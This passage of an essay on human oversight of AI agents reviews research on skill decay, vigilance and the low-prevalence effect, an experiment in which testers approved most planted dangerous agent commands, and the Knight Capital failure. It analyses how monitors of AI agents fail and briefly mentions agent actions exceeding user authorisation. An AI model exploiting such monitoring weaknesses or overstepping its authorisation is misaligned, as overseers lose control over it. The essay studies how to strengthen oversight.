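Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than three months. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and steers it along a planned route.

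With the autopilot off, the pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although few regularly practised without any automatic guidance. Their navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do but none had practised recently. Almost all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read from the chart and said aloud, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

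So the pilots mostly remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found a similar split in 1971, when they trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly, and overseeing AI agents depends almost entirely on mental skills.

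The 747 study can't show that automation caused the errors, because nobody had tested the pilots before they began using it and the study had no comparison group that kept navigating by hand. The 1971 experiment tested its pilots before and after, but they stopped flying altogether, whereas the Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months was presumably still reading plenty of it.

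### Programmers who learned with an assistant

The evidence on never-skilling comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and half worked without AI. All then took a quiz without AI.

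The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (P = .01). The paper gives this gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and explaining errors). The gap between the two groups was largest in debugging and smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. Both groups read a similar amount of code, but the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If that is right, people who used the assistant could understand code nearly as well as those who didn't, but were noticeably less able to check it.

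Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Experienced engineers can therefore also fail to learn a skill when their team adopts a tool they have never used and an agent does all the work with it.

People used the assistant in very different ways. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them into six groups.

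| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
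| Kept asking it to find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% that Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives for the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but people chose their own way of working, and those who asked good questions may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway. The best score in the table also comes from only two people.

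The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close or widen over months of work, because it lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more damage than a chat assistant, because people using a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask.

### From doing the work to catching mistakes

Most of these results concern doing a task or knowing about it. The endoscopists looked for growths unaided, and the pilots navigated by hand. An overseer might get worse at doing a task but not at noticing a machine's mistakes in it. A programmer who has forgotten the exact wording of a command can still see that a program deletes the wrong records.

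*The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the person in charge could still do the job without the AI. Collins would have failed that test in gravitational-wave physics, which he could judge but not do. Giving overseers work with known faults and counting how many they find would be more informative.

Casner and colleagues ran a similar test with the 747 pilots, making instruments fail during the flight and secretly disabling the warnings that would normally have announced the failures. Each pilot faced three failures. Pilots remarked on the problem in 47 of the 48 cases, but many then handled it poorly. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who made the comparison. When a heading indicator was wrong, only nine of the 16 identified the problem.

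Years of automation had evidently not stopped these pilots from noticing a faulty instrument. But the faults were fairly conspicuous, and the pilots knew researchers were watching. A bug in a pull request gives no visible signal like a moving needle. The pilots' weaknesses in comparing and diagnosing are more relevant to code review, but without a comparison group, these too might have nothing to do with automation.

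Wickens and Kessel made a more direct comparison before Bainbridge's paper. According to Strauch, they found that people detected failures in a system better when they were controlling it by hand than when they were monitoring an automatic controller. But this advantage was for people doing the task at the time. A person with her hands on the controls can feel the system respond differently, and she would lose that information as soon as she let go, even though her skill hadn't changed. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who gave up the work a year ago has become a worse monitor.

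The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest to testing whether leaving work to AI weakens people's ability to judge it. Finding errors is a large part of reviewing code, and Shen and Tamkin randomly chose which participants had the AI assistant. The results show that people who leave the work to AI can end up worse at finding errors in a new kind of code, but not that people forget how to find errors in a kind they already know. To test that, a company could have a random half of its reviewers stop writing code for six months, then compare how many known bugs each half finds.

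### Does reviewing count as practice?

The quiz results suggest that a reviewer who reads code all day is still getting some practice. Reading probably maintains her ability to read code, but it seems to be weaker practice for debugging unless she also traces faults to their causes and fixes some of them herself. The dart experiments suggest something similar, since people learned from watching when they had to commit to a prediction and then saw the answer.

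Casner and colleagues hoped that pilots might keep their skills by closely following what the computer was doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and this mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Attentive monitoring may have preserved the pilots' skills, or the weaker navigators may have been more prone to mind-wandering, in which case telling them to monitor more closely would achieve little.

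Others reply that new skills replace old ones. Few people worry that accountants can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads, and an engineer who writes less code may become better at describing what she wants and at designing large systems. This seems right about some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search easily corrects syntax errors. But the quiz did test the skills they thought an overseer would still need, and the group with the assistant did worse on those. They didn't measure whether that group had become better at anything else, such as directing an assistant.

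Knowing how to do a task can also help people check software that does it. In interviews about flight planning, six pilots said they preferred to let software do the exact calculations while they made rough estimates to check the result. They thought people learned to estimate, and to notice when a number looks wrong, by doing the calculations by hand. If so, the calculations are worth learning even for someone who will never need to do them again.

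### Practising by hand and in simulators

The obvious remedy is to schedule some work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Aviation rules also require recent practice, with different limits for different skills. As Casner and colleagues described them, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but would lose permission to fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding, after only six months.

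Researchers tested how well such practice works in an experiment with 46 students. They taught the students to plan flights with a circular slide rule until they made no mistakes, then tested them five times at two-week intervals. Everyone used the slide rule for the first and last tests. For the three tests in between, one group kept using the slide rule, another used software, and a third alternated between the two. From the first test to the last, the average score fell from 70% to 50% in the slide rule group, from 77% to 37% in the software group, and from 83% to 47% in the alternating group.

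Regular manual work halved the loss, from 40 percentage points to 20. Alternating reduced the loss little, if at all, but the alternating group had only 12 members and its loss did not differ reliably from that of either other group. The students had only just learned the method, so experts might well need less practice. The students also never found out which answers they had got wrong, which may be why even constant practice didn't keep their scores up. Bainbridge would have expected this, since she thought such knowledge develops through use and feedback together.

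People may also skip the practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio. Bainbridge described the opposite problem at a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

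Simulators let people practise on rare failures. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training should teach general problem-solving strategies and not just responses to particular faults. The 747 pilots offer some support, since those who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. For code review, a simulator could simply be a collection of old changes whose bugs were found later. A company could assemble one cheaply, but it would go out of date if the next model made different mistakes.

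An overseer who cannot keep up with an AI system and spends one hour in eight on practice checks an eighth fewer items. To catch as many errors in total, she needs a hit rate at least a seventh higher than it would have been without the practice, for instance 80% instead of 70%. The practice might be worth the time over several years.

As a machine improves, its operators need more training because the job itself gives them less practice. Bainbridge called it perhaps "the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 changes a day. If one in 20 has a serious bug, she has the chance to find about one a day. If agents improve until only one in 2,000 does, she will have that chance about once every 100 working days, and nearly all her experience of serious bugs will have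 to come from training.

The training may not always be worth paying for, because a machine that seldom fails leaves less harm to prevent. An airline can justify expensive simulators because a single crash may kill hundreds of people. A company might reasonably let its reviewers' skills decline if its agents only adjust the layout of a website, where anyone can undo a bad change in minutes.

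## How attention fails during long watches over reliable machines

A reviewer with intact skills and plenty of time can still approve a change she would have rejected on another day. It is hard to keep paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right, and psychologists have studied three effects that make it harder. The vigilance decrement is a fall in the share of targets people detect the longer they watch. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right.

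These failures of attention need different remedies, though people tend to call them all fatigue. A break may restore a tired watcher, but it doesn't change how rare bad items are, and that rarity can also cause misses.

### Radar operators and the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

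Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular jumps and press a button when it occasionally made a double jump. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or roughly one jump in 150, in watches that usually lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

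*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person can't keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would force them to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

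A double jump lasts only a moment, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, and that difference may matter a lot. In a 1971 review of the field, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signals stay in view. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better model for someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past than for someone who answers its prompts.

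### What false alarms reveal

A falling hit rate can have several causes, and researchers tell them apart by looking at false alarms. Suppose a watcher presses a button for 84% of signals and for 16% of events that aren't signals. An hour later, she catches only 69% of signals.

| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| She wants stronger evidence before she presses | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
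| Signals and other events look more alike to her | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| She looks away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which treats each event as giving the watcher a certain strength of evidence, spread along a bell curve. Sensitivity is how well she can tell signals from other events:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. At first, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. Researchers call the amount of evidence she demands before reporting a signal her criterion. If only her criterion becomes stricter, d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2. Looking away is a lapse, which can look like a mix of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion but is neither.

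### Rare targets and fresh eyes

In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, 13 volunteers searched images of simulated airport baggage for guns and knives. Wolfe told elEconomista that they missed about 7% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 30% when 2% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an earlier baggage experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 1%.

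These results apply more closely to someone answering prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments vanish, while screeners examine images that stay until they choose to move on.

The rarer a target is, the more often people may miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, which may explain some of the gap.

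Professionals are vulnerable too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six radiologists later missed fewer when they read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the cases had cancer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished and that the true effect may be smaller than the pooled average. However, *Visual Search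 of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to show one.

The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues think laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate the effect, because people at work seldom learn so quickly whether they were right. The user of an AI agent may be an exception, because when she approves a command and nothing visibly breaks, that probably feels like confirmation, even if the damage will appear later.

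### When a machine's reliability never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people operated a flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high for some people, stayed low for others, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

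After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. A good record may not fully explain this, because some of the constant routines were consistently poor. People may relax when they think they know what to expect from a machine.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore looks more like a decision, perhaps an unconscious one, to attend to something else than like an inability to concentrate. People who use AI agents nearly always have something else to attend to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each of the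 agent's steps is accurate and safe.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on people in this position. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

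The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check that is replacing these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed.

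Prompts seem to guarantee that a person checks everything, but in this experiment nearly seven out of eight dangerous commands got through anyway.

The testers' hit rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. But testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, and the later decline added only another 12 percentage points. Fading attention therefore doesn't explain most of the misses, since the testers don't seem to have been paying much attention even at the start.

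Alternatively, they may have looked at the command and not known it was dangerous. Anthropic reports no comparison group that only read and judged the commands, so the experiment can't show whether people weren't paying attention or didn't recognize the danger.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9, and they had only become more reluctant to refuse anything.

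### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The company had also largely settled on the automated mode already. A month earlier, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told Willison that almost everyone there used it.

The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a real user, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Their 13.6% catch rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for an engineer guarding her own company's database. But even if she caught dangerous commands at four times that rate, she would still miss nearly half of them.

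Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* was more cautious about the classifier, reporting that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The post described switching to the classifier as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August experiment therefore compares the classifier with typical users, not careful ones.

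### Time, habit or a different group of people

The fall from 17% to 5% could have occurred without a vigilance decrement, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures therefore come from different people. As an invented example, suppose 60% of testers were careful people who caught 25% of dangerous commands, and 40% were hasty people who caught 5%. Early on, the group would catch 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. If the careful testers had shorter sessions, perhaps because they asked the agent for less, only hasty ones would be left after 50 prompts, and the rate would fall to 5% without anyone's attention changing.

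If the decline did happen within individuals, it could come from time on watch or from the habit of clicking "approve". An experiment could give one group 50 prompts in 20 minutes and another group 50 prompts in two hours, then show everyone a dangerous command. The slower group should miss it more often if time on watch causes the decline, while both groups should miss it about equally often if repeated approval does. Giving everyone the same number of prompts would also keep hasty people from being overrepresented in the long sessions.

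A company would give people breaks if it wanted to undo an effect of time, but it would show them fewer prompts if it wanted to prevent a habit.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic takes Claude Code's 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't accept everything. But a person can reject a plan because she would rather do the job another way, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists some files. The 3% and 39% rejection rates are therefore consistent with inattentive users, and also with attentive users who see few bad commands and many plans they would like to change.

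If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.99% of prompts, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. The approval rate hardly distinguishes the two, and the real rate of 97% is lower than both.

People who refuse 3% of prompts refuse 300 out of every 10,000. At most one of those refusals stops a dangerous command. The other 299 or more stop something harmless, or something the user didn't want for another reason, so an overseer learns very little about danger from refusing. If she answers 100 prompts a day, she will see a dangerous one about every 100 working days. At the testers' hit rate of 13.6%, she would catch one about every 735 working days, or roughly every three years, and would refuse about 2,200 other prompts in between.

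Anthropic's settings data are better evidence that users don't value the approval prompts than that their attention fails, because users who turn off or bypass prompts have decided not to check. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

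### Exhausted, bored or playing the odds

Psychologists disagree about why hit rates fall during a watch. Some think that watching is harder than it looks and uses up a limited mental resource, so people become less able to tell signals from other events. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of this sensitivity in most of them. Breaks and stimulants help, as one would expect if a resource were running out. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets as a watch goes on, and caffeine reduces their decline.

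Others think that people get bored and their minds wander. They look less often, but still see the signals perfectly well when they do. A telephone call could easily bring a wandering mind back to the clock, but it wouldn't replace a used-up resource. One recent reanalysis of a large experiment also found that lapses of attention better explained apparent losses of sensitivity.

A third group of researchers thinks that watchers are responding sensibly to the odds. A. Craig reviewed 30 published studies and found that people tend to report more signals than there are at first. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, until their reports roughly match the true number. They catch fewer signals as a result, but they also raise fewer false alarms. Expectations clearly matter, since people who train with frequent signals detect more of them later, whatever the rate is by then.

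These explanations are hard to separate because most watchers make few false alarms. Their false alarm rate is already so close to zero that it can't visibly fall when they become stricter about what they report. Only their hit rate falls, so the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this problem undermines much of the modern evidence for exhaustion. Critics replied that the group had ignored large parts of the literature.

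Watchers' adjustment to the rarity of signals can't fully explain why they miss them, because a half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers without making double jumps more common. Exhaustion can't fully explain it either, because even people who have just started easily miss weapons that rarely appear. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation is enough and that several causes probably operate at once.

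Whether it is sensible to stop looking depends on how much harm a miss would do. If careful reading takes ten seconds a prompt, 10,000 prompts take about 28 hours. Reading them all is a poor use of an engineer's time if the one dangerous command would take her an afternoon to repair, but it is well worth doing if that command would delete her customers' records. She may also misjudge whether to keep reading, because she has to do the work and somebody else would suffer most of the harm.

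### Breaks, interruptions and planted tests

If overseers' attention runs out, they need shorter shifts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations rotate them and train them to recognise fatigue. If overseers are bored, interruptions and more varied work may help. These measures are unlikely to help much if an overseer has correctly learned that dangerous prompts almost never come. A company would have to change how often she sees them to alter her behaviour.

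Bainbridge considered artificially raising the number of signals, but warned against making the machine fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. Airport scanners avoid this problem by sometimes adding a fictitious gun or bomb to the image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test, so she has no reason to think the machine has failed or to trust it less.

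In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the real displays contained a T. For some students, the researchers mixed 250 real displays with 50 extra ones that all contained a T, which raised the overall share with a T to 25%. These students found more of the real Ts, with hardly any more false alarms. The benefit appeared to come from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback that followed each planted display.

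Adding 100 fake dangerous commands as tests to every 10,000 permission prompts would raise the share of dangerous-looking ones from 0.01% to about 1%, and people would have only 1% more to read. But in a further experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets helped people notice mainly real targets that resembled them. Overseers who practised on fake commands to delete a database might get no better at noticing one that sends a password to a stranger. Planted cases also did no better than a second reader in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

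Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the image they hadn't yet looked at removed it. Filming them improved their searches in general but didn't narrow the gap between how well they found rare and common targets.

Feedback can help or hurt, depending on the problem. Telling Mackworth's watchers how they were doing helped them keep up their performance, but item-by-item feedback makes people miss more rare targets in visual search. A company that tells reviewers "correct, that was harmless" thousands of times could easily make them worse at spotting harm.

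### Laboratory watches and real jobs

Vigilance research began with a failure in a real job, but most of the evidence since then comes from laboratories, where people watch a single display for simple changes and have little at stake. More complicated tasks give mixed results. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline in people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found no decline once several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic.

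Adams's result is a reason not to judge overseers only by whether their performance declines. A person can miss a steady 40% of errors all day, and a manager who looks only for a decline will find nothing wrong. The evidence from real work is also stronger for the effect of rarity than for the effect of time on watch. The radiologists who missed 30% of planted cancers were doing their normal jobs, and nothing suggests that they had been reading for too long. They could also study each image for as long as they liked, unlike the hurried cervical screeners.

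If rarity is the main problem for people who oversee agents, breaks would recover little. A software company could test this with the airports' method, by showing its engineers an occasional fake dangerous command at a random point in their ordinary work. It could record whether they refused the command, how long they had been working and how many prompts they had answered since their last break. Over several months, it could compare each engineer's results with her own at other times, instead of comparing testers who stopped early with testers who kept going.

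## Whether a person can step in before the harm is done

An overseer who refuses a dangerous permission prompt stops the command before it runs. If she finds a fault only after the machine has begun to act, she is racing against the damage. Stepping in prevents the harm only if

n + u + a < d

Here n is the time the overseer takes to notice the fault, u is the time she takes to understand it well enough to choose a response, and a is the time she takes to act. Their sum must be less than d, the time from the start of the fault until the harm can't be undone. Suppose an agent copies customer records to a public web page. If the overseer takes ten minutes to see the alert, twenty to find out which page it is, and two to take the page down, n + u + a is 32 minutes. If a stranger downloads the records 30 minutes after the agent posts them, the overseer is two minutes too late, even if she made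 no mistakes.

When harm builds up gradually, as it often does, a late intervention can still prevent the rest of it. Premise 5, that intervention often comes too late, means that n + u + a is often longer than d.

Wiener saw that an off switch doesn't prevent harm if people learn too late that they should use it. He compared people in charge of fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who can't stand up because they get no feedback from those muscles about their body's position. One of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, involved no great speed. Its owner could go bankrupt from the stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

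### Why understanding takes longest

An alarm can help a person notice a fault within a second or two, and pressing a stop button takes about as long. Understanding what has gone wrong is harder to speed up, especially for someone who was not in control when it happened.

Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift at the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a set of predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than a list of instrument readings. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has had no such preparation, so if he must act at once, he has very little information to go on.

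The automatic controller may also have hidden the problem from the operator. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic system can compensate for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. She therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness, a person's running picture of what is happening. People made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommended or made the choices. Then the system failed, and they had to decide alone. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. They knew the basic facts about as well, but understood less well what those facts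 meant for the task. Partial automation, which left some of the decisions to people, impaired them less.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. People who review agents' work are in much the same position. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who used coding agents became mentally distant from the code they had to review, and then had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. To intervene in the middle of a task, developers would also need to know the agent's goal, what it had done and what it was about to do.

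### Taking back the wheel

Automated driving provides the most precise measurements of how long people need to take over. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control of a car travelling at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when they had been watching the road. They typically took longer when they had been reading, although the slowest then needed about 21 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

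People can respond faster when they have to. Zhang and colleagues, who combined 129 studies in 2019, found that drivers took over from automated vehicles sooner in urgent situations and later if they were holding a device such as a phone. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers decided more quickly but generally responded less well.

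Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being fully in control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after the automation switched off. A car designer who allowed for only the first few seconds would badly underestimate how long recovery takes.

These drivers had several advantages over someone overseeing an AI agent. In most of the experiments, they took over in response to a signal, so they hardly had to notice anything themselves. They were also returning to a task they knew well, and they could see what they needed to know through the windscreen. An engineer who has to work out why an agent is deleting files may first need to read pages of its earlier actions, so her u is more likely to be minutes or hours than seconds.

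### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market while the firm's staff tried to work out what was wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock trading, investigated and published the official account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the commission's findings.

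Knight's automated router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router was supposed to count the shares it bought and stop at 1,000. Power Peg, an old function in the router, could no longer do this. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and moved the counting step elsewhere in 2005, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, reusing Power Peg's activation signal. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. Orders carrying the signal would trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

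| Time on 1 August | What happened | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From about 8:01 | An internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | 97 e-mails reached a group of staff before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without limit | Senior staff saw a large volume of shares piling up in one account |
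| 9:30 to about 10:15 | The router traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks | Technology staff looked for the cause while trading continued, and one attempted fix made the problem worse |
| About 10:15 | The orders stopped | Knight held unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, on which it lost more than $460 million |

The SEC's order doesn't give exact times for each step staff took within the 45 minutes, but it shows which part of the condition failed. Staff noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, so n was short once trading began. Warning e-mails had been arriving for 89 minutes before then, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

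Knight's staff took much longer to understand the problem. The account where the shares appeared held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from. Knight's main risk monitor didn't display the account's limit or sound an alarm when trading exceeded it, and it was late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

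In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They may have suspected it because it was the most recent change, which is often a sensible guess. But without the new code, the activation signal started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute that the orders continued. If losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes might have limited the loss to around $50 million instead of $460 million. Staff needed to know the cause to repair the router, but to disconnect it they only needed to know that the orders were wrong and that stopping would do less harm than continuing.

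That choice was probably harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting one of its main routers over a false alarm would have been expensive. The SEC faulted the company for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A written rule would have shortened u, because staff would have done most of the thinking before the emergency.

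Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their direct access to the market.

### Stopping automatically

No person could have stopped Knight's router as soon as it went wrong. If the positions grew at an even pace, the router passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, and that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

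Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it hadn't connected the account's limit to anything that could stop the router.

The main drawback of an automatic stop is that it sometimes halts a machine that is working properly. Suppose a needless halt costs a broker $1 million in lost business, while a timely one saves $450 million. The automatic stop is worth having as long as it causes fewer than 450 needless halts for each disaster it prevents. But after a hundred false alarms, staff may switch it off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

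Stopping also has to be safe. A broker can disconnect a router, but an aircraft has to keep flying. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Somebody also has to notice if the safeguard itself stops working, as Bainbridge noted of alarms.

People can still step in when a failure unfolds more slowly. Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" with emergency actions they have practised until they hardly need to think, although this takes frequent training on realistic simulators. If the response has too many steps for a person to finish in time, engineers can automate some and leave the rest to a well-practised operator.

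### Undoing it later

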